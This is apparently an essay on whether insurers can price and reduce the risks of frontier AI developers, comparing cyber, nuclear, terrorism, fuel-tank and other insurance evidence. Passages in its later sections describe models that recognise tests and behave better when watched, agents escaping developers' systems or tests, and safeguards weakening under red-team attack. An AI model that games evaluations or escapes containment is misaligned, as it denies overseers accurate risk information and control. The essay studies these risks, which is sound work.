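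The loss ratio is even weaker evidence of whether insurers have charged enough for an attack much worse than NotPetya. In 2023 the cyber insurer Coalition estimated that American insurers should expect a loss above $30bn once in 250 years. A one-in-250 chance of losing $30bn costs $120m a year on average. In an ordinary year, the industry's figures would look much the same whether or not its premiums included that $120m.

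Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was the first serious test of cyber insurance pricing. Schwarcz and Wolff report that a huge rise in claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums in response. Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to COVID-19, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers and frightened the public, making people easier for criminals to deceive. He notes that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, and concludes that insurers failed to foresee the effects of a pandemic but have otherwise priced cyber risk well.

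The pandemic probably made matters worse, but it can't explain all of this if the rise in claims began in 2019. WannaCry was ransomware, so insurers already knew about this kind of attack, but they misjudged how often criminals would use it and how much victims would pay. Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, an opinion piece on a security specialist's blog, goes further and says that insurers have consistently mispriced cyber cover while they learned, often draining their reserves. The events of 2020 fit that claim much better than those of 2017.

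### What cyber insurers know about each client

The American government once hoped that cyber insurers would do what some people now expect of AI insurers. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. As Schwarcz and Wolff describe the reasoning, insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, offer discounts to clients that used them, and update their policies every year, much faster than the government could change a regulation. Companies would secure their networks to get cyber insurance, just as people install smoke detectors to get fire insurance.

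Cyber insurers lacked data on most attacks. California passed the country's first data breach notification law in 2002, which required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal information, and other states followed. Companies could keep most other attacks secret. Early cyber policies therefore mainly covered data breaches, the one kind of attack that insurers could count. As their cover expanded, most insurers began to price by revenue and industry, and Trout accepts that their good record across cyber insurance as a whole is little evidence that they price each client accurately.

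The best example of cyber insurers changing what clients do is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Many insurers refuse cover to companies that do not use it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making it standard. An insurer that believes the safeguard is worth having can require it without knowing how much it reduces a client's risk.

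A cyber insurer has to check that clients use the safeguards it asks for. A company can truthfully say on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication while leaving some old accounts with only a password. Insurers' own claims files may not show which safeguards a client had when the attack happened, partly because lawyers sometimes prefer to leave this out. According to CSIS, the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' safeguards. Multi-factor authentication probably spread faster because insurers demanded it, but that does not show that insured companies suffered fewer break-ins as a result.

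### Nuclear insurers

American insurers have covered nuclear reactors for almost seventy years with very few accidents to learn from. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private layer of liability cover, sends specialised engineers to inspect each site. It uses their findings to calculate an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the site's base premium. It also gives the operator the inspection report, including recommendations. The pool has no competitor for this cover, so an operator that dislikes the inspection cannot switch insurers.

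The ratings seem to measure something real. According to Trout, they correlate with the reports of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index compiled by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up to police itself after Three Mile Island. The insurers could have based their ratings on the regulator's reports, which are public. INPO usually keeps its index private, so the correlation with it is stronger evidence, unless the insurers had seen it too.

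Trout does not say how large the surcharge can be, but the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1m a year. If a poor rating raised that by half, the operator would pay an extra $550,000 a year, or about $6.9m in today's money over 20 years at 5% interest. Avoiding the surcharge might justify spending on better training or new pumps, but not on a new containment building.

Most of the pressure on nuclear operators probably comes from sources other than premiums. Trout points to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, which requires its members to belong to INPO. INPO inspects plants and usually keeps its findings confidential. When one utility ignored its warnings, INPO sent them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. That threat to executives' careers was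 much larger than any surcharge. The case shows that a condition of cover can be powerful when other utilities and the government back it, but it is little evidence of how well prices work.

Insurers may also have predicted reactor accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied serious core damage about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's best-known estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000 years. Trout calls this a difference of two orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of 50. He cites a 1992 study of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

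That is good evidence against the government's estimate, but weaker evidence that the insurers foresaw the risk. A premium covers more than expected losses, so it can imply a higher accident rate than the insurer expects. The study also came out two years after Three Mile Island, which may already have raised premiums. With the 95 reactors in today's scheme, one accident in 400 reactor-years would mean about one every four years, but no American power reactor has had a core-damage accident since 1979. Either reactors have become much safer, which is likely, or the premiums were too high, and the insurers could make a profit in both cases.

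Insurers in the nuclear pool have gradually passed less of the risk to reinsurers, so they seem to have become more confident in their prices. After inflation, however, the pool offers no more cover than it did in 1957. Its record concerns the first few hundred million dollars of losses, so it is weak evidence of how well the pool would price an accident as large as Fukushima.

### Terrorism and pandemics before and after the great losses

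Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars had done little to change this practice. The attacks of 11 September did about $80bn of damage. Insurers paid $32.5bn of that, more than for any previous event, and then either dropped terrorism cover or charged far more for it. The price per dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

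The price of O'Hare's terrorism insurance rose 275-fold in a few weeks, far more than the danger did. The old price was almost certainly too low, and the new one probably reflected insurers' fear and shortage of capital as well as the risk. Companies now sell insurers models of terrorism risk, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing. There is some evidence that premiums differ between economic sectors according to risk.

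Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well. They already used records of past epidemics to estimate how many extra deaths a pandemic might cause, and European rules (Solvency II) required them to hold capital for one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they had not expected governments to close businesses for months. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

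Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk competently when they know it exists but are unsure how likely or how large it is, and fail badly when the risk has never occurred to them. He adds that governments, markets and businesses failed to foresee the same events, so insurers did no worse than anyone else. Some of the cases fit his distinction between known and unforeseen risks better than others.

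| Risk | What insurers knew beforehand | What happened | Does the distinction fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents | They priced damage to the core | The business stayed profitable | Yes |
| Deaths in a pandemic | They modelled extra deaths | Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well | Yes |
| Cyberattacks in 2017 | Cyber insurers expected large attacks | Cyber loss ratio of 32.4%, but heavy claims on other policies | For cyber policies only |
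| Ransomware in 2019–21 | They had already paid for WannaCry | Many premiums doubled or tripled | Doubtful |
| Business closures in a pandemic | Many thought they had excluded pandemics | Heavy losses after court rulings | Doubtful |
| Terrorism in 2001 | They had seen attacks costing hundreds of millions | $32.5bn of insured losses | Doubtful |

Insurers had heard of ransomware, pandemics and terrorism. Trout can say that the scale of coordinated attacks or the length of the lockdowns surprised them, but almost any bad surprise counts as unforeseen if described precisely enough. This makes the distinction between known and unforeseen risks hard to use in advance. Insurers know the general danger of AI but not the details, so nobody could say today whether a given AI disaster is one they know about or one that will surprise them.

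In several of these failures, insurers covered a risk without charging for it. Terrorism cover was free, property policies did not mention cyberattacks, and insurers thought they had excluded pandemics. Cyber insurers did charge for ransomware, but too little. A compulsory policy for AI developers could avoid the most common mistake by naming the catastrophes it covers, so that the insurer has to price each one. Trout also proposes that the law require insurers to search regularly for threats they have not considered, perhaps together with the government.

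### Leaking fuel tanks

Loss ratios and inspections don't show whether insurance reduces harm. To find out, researchers have to compare accidents among otherwise similar people with different insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) did this for underground fuel tanks at petrol stations in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*.

Underground fuel tanks can rust and leak fuel into drinking water. From 1988, federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for a leak, either with at least $1m of private insurance or through a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up almost identical funds. Owners paid a small annual registration fee, typically $100 per tank, regardless of the tank's condition, and a fuel tax covered the rest. The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money in the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims,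 and tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

Private premiums depended heavily on the tank. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled one more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums in today's money and cost only about $2,600 to $3,000 more to buy. In 1997, one of three insurers refused to cover a typical bare steel system from 1975.

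Yin and colleagues compared how many leaks stations reported before and after Michigan changed its system.

| State | Leaks per 100 stations a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 stations a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

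Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's annual rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 stations than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across roughly 26,000 stations, that is about 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. An average clean-up cost $125,000, so Michigan avoided about $400m in costs.

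The study also tested other explanations for the fall in Michigan's leaks. Station closures don't explain it, because the share of stations still operating fell by 56 percentage points in Michigan and 57 in Illinois. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to protect their premiums, but this was risky because federal law fined them $11,000 a day for not reporting, inspectors checked for leaks when a tank closed, and buyers usually tested a site before paying for it. Falling leaks also don't explain why Michigan changed its system, since its officials expected more claims than the other states did.

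The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Michigan began with the highest leak rate, so it had the most room to improve. If its rate had fallen by 46%, as Illinois's did, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 stations. The actual rate was 0.94 lower than that, which implies about 2,000 fewer leaks over eight years instead of 3,200. Only one state switched, so something else that changed in Michigan around 1995 could also account for part of the difference.

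The comparison is also between private insurance and a public fund with a flat fee, not between insurance and no insurance. It supports charging by risk and strengthens the case against a government backstop that charges everyone the same. But it can't show that insurance would make a developer more careful than it is now, with most of its largest potential liabilities uninsured.

*Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?* explains why insurance might work better than ordinary enforcement for underground storage tanks. It finds that fines after a leak deter small firms too little because they can go bankrupt, and that firms ignore safety rules because agencies cannot monitor them all. Frontier AI differs on both counts because the largest developers could pay much bigger judgments than a petrol station could, and there are so few of them that an agency could realistically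 inspect every one.

### Deaths at work and on the road

Employers pay for workers' compensation through compulsory insurance or, if they are large enough, by insuring themselves. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, used a 1982 national survey of workers and new federal data on deaths at work. They found that the death rate varied with the benefits workers could claim, and estimated that it would be more than 20% higher without workers' compensation.

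Workers' compensation can also weaken care, since workers with better benefits have more reason to file claims and to take longer to recover. Moore and Viscusi (1992), in *Social Insurance in Market Contexts*, found that employers' incentive to improve safety was the stronger effect. They stress that this incentive depends on tying an employer's costs to its safety record. A large employer's premium depends mostly on its own past injuries, because it has enough of them for its record to be meaningful, while a small employer's depends mostly on its industry's average.

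The 20% figure calls for some caution because every state already had such a scheme in 1982, so Moore and Viscusi had to estimate what would happen without one from differences in how generous the schemes were. The figure also combines the effect of making employers pay injured workers regardless of fault with the effect of how insurers charge for that duty. An AI mandate that left developers liable only for negligence would copy the insurers' pricing but not the no-fault duty.

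Evidence from car insurance suggests the opposite. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, a period in which most states made insurance compulsory. Many uninsured drivers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too little money to pay damages, and compulsory cover is supposed to make such people more careful.

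Laws requiring car insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. One estimate of their direct effect on road deaths showed fewer deaths and another showed more, but neither was statistically significant. The laws clearly increased deaths only when Cohen and Dehejia separated them from enforcement measures, such as checking a driver's insurance at registration, which were associated with fewer deaths. One explanation is that people who bought insurance because they had to may have driven less carefully, while those who stayed uninsured may have driven more carefully to avoid being caught.

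To isolate the first group, Cohen and Dehejia used the laws as a statistical instrument, something that changes insurance but should affect deaths only through it. They estimated that each percentage point fewer uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths, so a fall of 2.4 points would lead to about 5% more. This result seems to depend on details of the model. In its simplest form, the method divides the laws' effect on deaths by their effect on uninsured drivers. Cohen and Dehejia's simplest estimate of the effect on deaths was negative, so that division would suggest that insurance saved lives. An earlier study by other researchers found no significant effect on deaths.

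The study found stronger evidence on no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurer after an accident and lose part of their right to sue the other driver. These laws were associated with about 6% more traffic deaths, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year if they applied nationally. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the four years around each law, and earlier studies disagreed. The result still gives some support to the view that people take less care when they owe less, which is a reason for caution about capping AI developers' liability or shielding them from lawsuits.

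The difference between tanks and cars fits Shavell's prediction that insurers would find it easier to check for a safety device than to monitor how people behave. An insurer can find out that a tank has two walls and was installed in 1997, but in the years Cohen and Dehejia studied, it could not see whether a driver was speeding or tired. Bad driving raised a premium only after it led to an accident or a fine.

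### Why large, rare losses are harder to price

Premiums worked best for fuel tanks, where insurers could see in advance most of what made a leak likely, and where the discount for a better tank was larger than its extra cost. Leaks were also common enough for insurers to notice when their prices were wrong. An insurer covering 1,000 Michigan stations in the early 1990s would have had about 65 leaks a year. If it had expected only six or seven, it would have discovered the mistake within months.

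Suppose an insurer covers five frontier developers and believes that each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic accident, when the true chance is 1%. The insurer would be charging a tenth of the right price, yet there is a 60% chance that ten years would pass without an accident. During that time, a cautious rival that charged the right price would look overpriced. Even after one accident, the insurer could not tell from its claims whether the true chance was 1% or 3%.

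Telling a careful developer from a careless one by their claims would take even longer. If the careful one has a 0.5% chance of an accident each year and the careless one 1%, their chances of going ten years without an accident are about 95% and 90%. Tying premiums to past losses seems to have made workplaces safer, but these two developers would almost always pay the same premium under that method.

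Insurers can also price visible features, as they did with the age and material of a tank. But they knew how those features affected the risk of a leak because thousands of tanks had leaked and engineers understood rust. Reactor insurers had few accidents to study and relied on inspections by engineers who understood how a reactor could fail. Reactors also change slowly, so what an inspector learns one year is still useful the next.

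A legislature could supply some of the conditions that helped in other industries, such as a single insurer that developers could not leave for a more lenient one. But it could not create a long record of claims, so an insurer would have to judge developers' risk mainly by inspecting and testing their systems before anything went wrong.

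## Whether insurers can measure the risk of a frontier AI developer

An insurer with no past claims to study has to set its price using other evidence. It first measures exposure, meaning how much of the risky activity the client does, such as how many miles its lorries drive. It then works out the steps by which that activity could lead to a loss and asks experts how likely each one is. Where it can, it tests the client's equipment. Finally, it adds a surcharge in case it has misjudged the risk. Trout says that insurers usually do this only when a single loss could be very large, because it costs more than working from old claims.

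Suppose an insurer is considering a $2bn policy for a developer and worries that criminals will steal one of the developer's models. The insurer's experts estimate a 5% chance of a theft in a given year, a 20% chance that a stolen model would do at least $2bn of damage, and a 50% chance that courts would hold the developer liable. Multiplied together, these give a 0.5% chance of a full claim each year, or $10m in expected annual claims. But all three figures are guesses. If each should be twice as high, the expected claims are $80m, and if each should be half as high, they are $1.25m.

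Insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk. Trout reports that cyber policies typically cost between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy limit a year, and cover for technology companies' professional mistakes between 0.3% and 3%. Insurers quoted him at least 6% for a frontier developer. At that rate, the $2bn policy would cost $120m a year, twelve times the experts' central estimate of the claims. With a surcharge that large, a careful developer can end up paying almost as much as a careless one. If better security halved the chance of theft, expected claims would fall by $5m, but the premium would fall by only about 4% unless the insurer also cut its surcharge.

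Underwriters may also trust their clients too much. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), the report on which CSIS based its proposal for an industry pool, cites a survey of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Nearly half thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may have picked clients that manage AI risk better than most, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

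### Using tests in place of claims

The July report proposes a formula for pricing AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of one failure. Probability is how often the agent fails per use, and exposure is how much the client uses it. The next two factors adjust the price for the agent's design and the industry it works in. The accumulation factor accounts for the risk that one fault will affect many clients at once.

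Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. Suppose another airline wants cover for that kind of mistake. The insurer runs 2,000 test conversations, and the chatbot makes false promises in ten (0.5%). It handles 400,000 conversations a year, so the insurer expects 2,000 false promises. If one in twenty of the customers affected claims $600, the expected claims come to $60,000. The insurer takes off 20% because employees approve large refunds, adds 25% for accumulation (the risk that many policyholders claim at once), makes no adjustment for the sector and wants a margin of 25% of the premium. The premium is $60,000 × 0.8 × 1.25 ÷ 0.75, or $80,000. An airline whose chatbot made two false promises in the same tests would pay $16,000.

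Trout and colleagues prefer such tests to claims data for two reasons. The tests measure the particular system, which may have much better safeguards than another built on the same model, and they measure it as it is now. There is some evidence that tests can distinguish between developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from comparable models by different companies, the results varied greatly, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

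The report also recommends simulated attacks, in which testers try to make a system leak data or move money without permission. These show how bad a failure could be, so an insurer can use them to set the severity figure. For systems made of several agents, testers can corrupt one agent's output and check whether the other agents pass on the error. The report treats usage as a better measure of exposure than revenue, because a company's use of AI can jump when it moves from a trial to everyday operation while its revenue stays the same.

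### What the products on sale measure

Most AI insurance on sale in 2026 covers businesses that use AI. Munich Re's performance cover, aiSure, which deals mainly with models that become less accurate as the world changes, is probably the easiest to price. A bank that uses a model to spot fraudulent payments soon learns which of the model's predictions were right, so an insurer can collect thousands of results before it sets a price.

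The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has written a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a business must install specified safeguards, such as a filter that checks whether an agent's answers rest on its sources. The agent must also reach set scores in tests. Outside evaluators repeat the tests every quarter, and the company revises the standard just as often. The main international standard, ISO 42001, requires businesses to plan and document their checks but sets no pass mark and does not mention invented facts.

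The report describes how insurers could use a standard of this kind. An auditor would inspect the client's safeguards and report the faults, and the client would have time to fix them before a second round. Testers would then return every few months to try the newest attacks. A client that left faults in place would pay more or lose its cover. Insurers would get much better information than they do from a yearly questionnaire, but that information would concern the business that deploys the agent. AIUC-1 contains no requirements for the company that supplies the underlying model.

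Lloyd's insurers back Armilla's policies, which emphasise cover for facts invented by AI and wider liability for AI errors. Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC focus on copyright claims and mistakes by technology companies, while Apollo's ibott unit focuses on autonomous systems, including a programme for Uber's self-driving vehicles. Leung and colleagues compared these products using the sellers' public statements and warn that the contracts may cover less.

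None of these products is meant to price the chance that a frontier developer causes a disaster. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that begin with a failure of the underlying model, because three developers supply more than 80% of the market. An insurer that followed this advice could price its policies knowing almost nothing about how safe OpenAI or Anthropic is. The report nevertheless calls this market a proving ground for covering developers later. Insurers would learn to run tests and investigate failures, but they would learn much less about accidents that have never happened, because the airline's premium depends on mistakes that show up within a few thousand conversations.

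Even for ordinary AI failures, nobody seems to have shown publicly that tests of AI systems predict insurance claims. An article in Insurance Thought Leadership says that underwriters need an observable measure of an AI system that tracks how often losses happen, how large they are and how they add up across clients, but reports no known public demonstration of one. It quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which says that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". The tests are run under controlled conditions rather than in the everyday use where losses happen.

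The same article objects that Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both evaluate AI systems and sell insurance, so their results are not independent. Weil would see this as a strength, because an insurer that evaluates systems badly loses money. That argument is weaker for specialists that sell policies on behalf of other insurers, because those insurers pay most of the claims.

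### What an insurer could look at in a developer

Supporters of insurance have suggested several measures for rating frontier developers. The judgments in the table rest mostly on reasoning, because developers have had few insured losses to check them against.

| Measure | How well it is likely to predict harm | How a developer could game it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, but a safe model and a dangerous one can use the same amount | Make more of the improvements after the main training run | Each year, the same amount produces a more capable model |
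| Tests of dangerous capabilities | They show what damage is possible, but not how likely it is | Stop testing before finding the most the model can do | With the next model, or a better way of using the current one |
| Tests of safeguards | Well for common failures, poorly for rare ones | Train the model on the test questions | Within months, as attackers find new methods |
| Scope of deployment | Well for everyday failures, poorly for accidents inside the laboratory | Release through partners whose use the insurer does not count | Daily, though the developer's own records can keep it current |
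| Security | Plausibly well for theft, since cyber insurers already use it | Tidy up before an inspection | With each newly discovered flaw |

Computing power is the easiest of these to verify, because a developer can hardly hide a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars from an insurer that reads its accounts. It measures activity, like the power output once used to set reactor operators' fees, so a developer cannot reduce it by taking more care.

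Tests give better evidence of care, but they cannot show that a failure is extremely rare. If a system passes 10,000 tests without failing, a statistician can say with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about three times in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. The airline's insurer can accept that because each failure costs $600. But suppose one particular failure would cause a disaster, and the insurer wants to know that its yearly chance is below 1%. At a million tasks a day, that means less than one failure in 36.5 billion tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 110 billion tests without a failure.

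Simulated attacks avoid some of this problem, because skilled attackers look for the disastrous failure directly. Trout and colleagues say that a system that resists sustained attack is less likely to cause an extreme loss. That is reasonable if the insurer remembers that the result shows only that one team, with limited time and access, did not find a way to make the system fail. A model's refusals can also weaken during a long conversation, so a safeguard that holds at the first request may fail at the tenth.

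Tests may also understate a model's risk. Researchers have found that some recent models can often tell a test from real use, and that a model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of 50 risky situations in real use, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers would see the dangerous behaviour only once in 1,000 tests, so the insurer would underestimate the danger twentyfold. More tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident in the wrong figure. A developer whose model was better at spotting tests would also look safer than its competitors and might pay a lower premium, even if the developer had not intended to cheat.

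Insurers can reduce this error by making tests more realistic and by checking how the model behaves in actual use. Trout and colleagues also consider examining a model's internal workings after an accident, but they say researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and developers would have to reveal trade secrets. They recommend lower premiums for clients that give evaluators deeper access. That is sensible for developers too, although access only helps an insurer judge the risk, and what the insurer finds may justify a higher premium.

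Insurers have the most experience measuring security. Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent protection, and they can scan a company's network from outside in minutes. Such a scan might show how easily thieves could steal a model, but not whether an AI agent could get out of the developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To find that out, the insurer's engineers would have to inspect where the developer trains and tests its models.

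All these ratings go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete without help has doubled in about four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it and shipped 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that had tested Anthropic's models in March would have known little about what the company could do by May. Quarterly tests would help, as would Weil's rule that a major new training run triggers a new assessment.

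### Whether a crude price is better than none

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to base developers' premiums on size and industry, and therefore to do little for safety. Trout replies that even such crude premiums can limit deployment, which competition for customers has probably made too widespread.

An example shows how much of the benefit could remain if this argument is right. Two developers each have ten possible deployments, which would earn profits of $1m, $2m and so on up to $10m a year. Each deployment causes $0.5m of expected harm a year if the developer is careful and $6.5m if the developer is careless. Neither developer would have to pay for the harm itself, and insurers add no loading to expected claims.

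| Premium per deployment | Careful developer's deployments | Careless developer's deployments | Total expected harm | Total profit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | $70m | $40m |
| $3.5m for both | 7 | 7 | $49m | $49m |
| $0.5m for the careful one, $6.5m for the careless one | 10 | 4 | $31m | $58m |

The crude premium makes both developers drop their three least profitable deployments, even though all of the careful developer's were worth having. Society gets half of what it would under an accurate premium. The crude premium also gives the careless developer no reason to become careful. Accurate premiums would leave it with $8m a year and the careful developer with $50m, so it would spend up to $42m a year to make the change.

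Trout's reply therefore works for part of the problem, as long as the premium rises with the activity that creates the danger. A premium is less certain to do so for frontier developers than for most companies. They sell general-purpose models to customers in nearly every industry, so an insurer learns little from knowing their sector. Some of the worst accidents could also happen before a model has any customers, when a premium based on revenue or users would not yet have risen.

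Trout also points out that a government agency would find a developer's risk just as hard to judge, since nearly all the expertise is in the industry. His proposed mutual could borrow engineers from developers. They would understand the systems, but they would be rating their own employers or their employers' competitors.

### Collecting incidents and imagining disasters

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents. Each record would describe the system, the harm, its cost and causes, and who was involved, and would include the agent's logs where possible. Public databases rarely give the cost of an incident, which is what an insurer needs most. Insurers and developers keep their own records private. Agents can also fail without anyone noticing because they keep producing plausible answers, so some incidents would go unrecorded unless the client used software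 to detect them.

The report's best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which insurers and American anaesthetists pooled confidential malpractice claims in the 1980s and 1990s and used them to write safer procedures. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed them. The death rate fell from one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the report credits the project as a major cause. Better monitoring equipment and drugs may also have played a part. Anaesthetists treat millions of patients, so the project had many similar claims to study. The few frontier developers could supply plenty of data on near misses, but very little on disasters if those stay rare.

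Rising use makes even common incidents hard to interpret. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times each year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80% in two years, though the company cautioned that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. But a developer's insurer pays for all incidents, and their total roughly quadrupled.

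According to the report, American competition law already lets insurers pool claims data, so they could start such a database without a new law. They have often chosen not to, because each hopes its own data will give it an advantage. Large cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company only in 2021. The report predicts that AI data will lose their value within months, which would give insurers less reason to keep them private. Like Schwarcz and Wolff, it recommends that governments require reports of severe incidents. The EU's AI Act already requires some reports, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

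Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose another way to fill the gap, drawing on the American terrorism insurance programme. Each year the Treasury publishes a detailed imaginary attack and requires all but the smallest insurers in the programme to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants cost more than $240bn. The programme costs the government only $4m to $7m a year.

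The essay proposes running the same exercise for AI disasters. RAND, an American research institute, has already held war games about losing control of AI systems, but without insurers' estimates of the damage. As an easier start, Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury choose an AI-enabled terrorist attack as one year's scenario.

These exercises would help insurers estimate the size of a loss and see which clients one event would hit together. They would help less with comparing the risks of different developers, because the Treasury describes an attack that has already succeeded and does not ask how likely it was. In the theft example, insurers would learn more about the $2bn of damage but nothing about the 5% chance, which depends more on the developer's security. In an AI exercise, the government could also ask insurers to estimate the chance of the same disaster at a developer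 with strong safeguards and at one with weak safeguards, then compare their answers.

### Evidence that premiums separate developers

If several insurers working separately gave the same developer similar ratings, their premiums would reflect something besides guesswork. The insurers could still all be wrong, so someone would have to compare the ratings with what happened afterwards.

Cyber insurance shows why the ratings have to come first. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurers, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios paid out an average of 29% of their premiums in recent years, far less than the market as a whole. Trout and colleagues see this partly as a sign that choosing clients carefully and advising them well reduces losses. But these insurers were picked out by their low losses, and some of them were probably lucky. The evidence would be stronger if the same insurers stayed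 in the best quarter year after year.

The insurer could record its ratings of AI developers each year, and an outside body could count serious incidents short of a catastrophe, such as agents escaping from tests. Suppose a careful developer has two a year on average and a careless one has four. In one year, there is about a 27% chance that the careless developer has no more incidents than the careful one. Over six years, the chance falls to about 3%, but by then both companies would have replaced their models many times. If the outside body also counted minor incidents, and these were ten times as common, it could reach the same confidence in about seven months.

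A count of incidents would be misleading if a careful developer reported its incidents and a careless one hid them, so the outside body doing the counting would need access to both companies' records. It would also have to adjust for size, since a company with more users will usually have more incidents. Insurers could check their ratings against how models behave in real use, where a model is less likely to treat the situation as a test.

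Finally, the difference in price would have to be large enough to matter to the developer. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. On a $120m premium for $2bn of cover, a 40% discount would save a developer $48m a year. That would pay for many safety engineers, but not for the $300m precaution in the earlier examples.

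## Whether precautions against insurable losses also reduce uninsurable ones

Even an insurer that measured each developer's risk perfectly would charge only for losses up to its policy limit. Weil accepts this, but argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses are largely the same ones that prevent uninsurable ones. His examples are tighter security against model theft, stronger containment of AI systems, and closer monitoring of what agents do. If he is right, a premium on the first $2bn of a loss also provides some protection against a loss of $2tn, but nobody seems to have measured whether the precautions overlap as much as he argues.

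### The overlap as a number

The elasticity in Weil's damages formula can express this assumption. Here it is the percentage by which uninsurable tail risk falls when a precaution cuts insurable risk by 1%. At an elasticity of 0, the precaution leaves tail risk unchanged, and below 0 it increases that risk.

If a precaution prevents half of one kind of failure, the precaution's elasticity is that failure's share of the tail risk divided by that failure's share of the insurable risk. The shares below are invented and describe a developer whose insurer expects $20m a year in claims.

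| Precaution | Share of insurable risk it addresses | Share of tail risk it addresses | Saved on premium if it prevents half | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a chatbot's answers for invented facts | 50% | 0% | $5m | 0 |
| Limiting the payments an agent can make | 20% | 4% | $2m | 0.2 |
| Containing agents during tests and use | 20% | 60% | $2m | 3 |

The developer saves most on its premium by checking for invented facts, which does nothing about a catastrophe. Containment does far more for the public but lowers the premium no more than a limit on payments does. How far precautions against insurable losses also reduce uninsurable ones therefore depends on which precautions earn a discount, and a policy that covers many everyday failures will steer developers towards the wrong ones. This is a good argument for the narrow mandate that Trout prefers, because an insurer that covered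 only catastrophes would give no discount for fixing invented facts.

The strongest argument for a high elasticity is that the size of an accident often depends on what happens after the developer loses control. An escaped agent might cause a few million dollars in damage at a well-defended company and billions at a hospital network. Thieves could use a stolen model for petty fraud or to attack a power grid. If the developer has no influence over which of these happens, preventing the escape or the theft reduces accidents of every size in the same proportion, and the elasticity is exactly 1.

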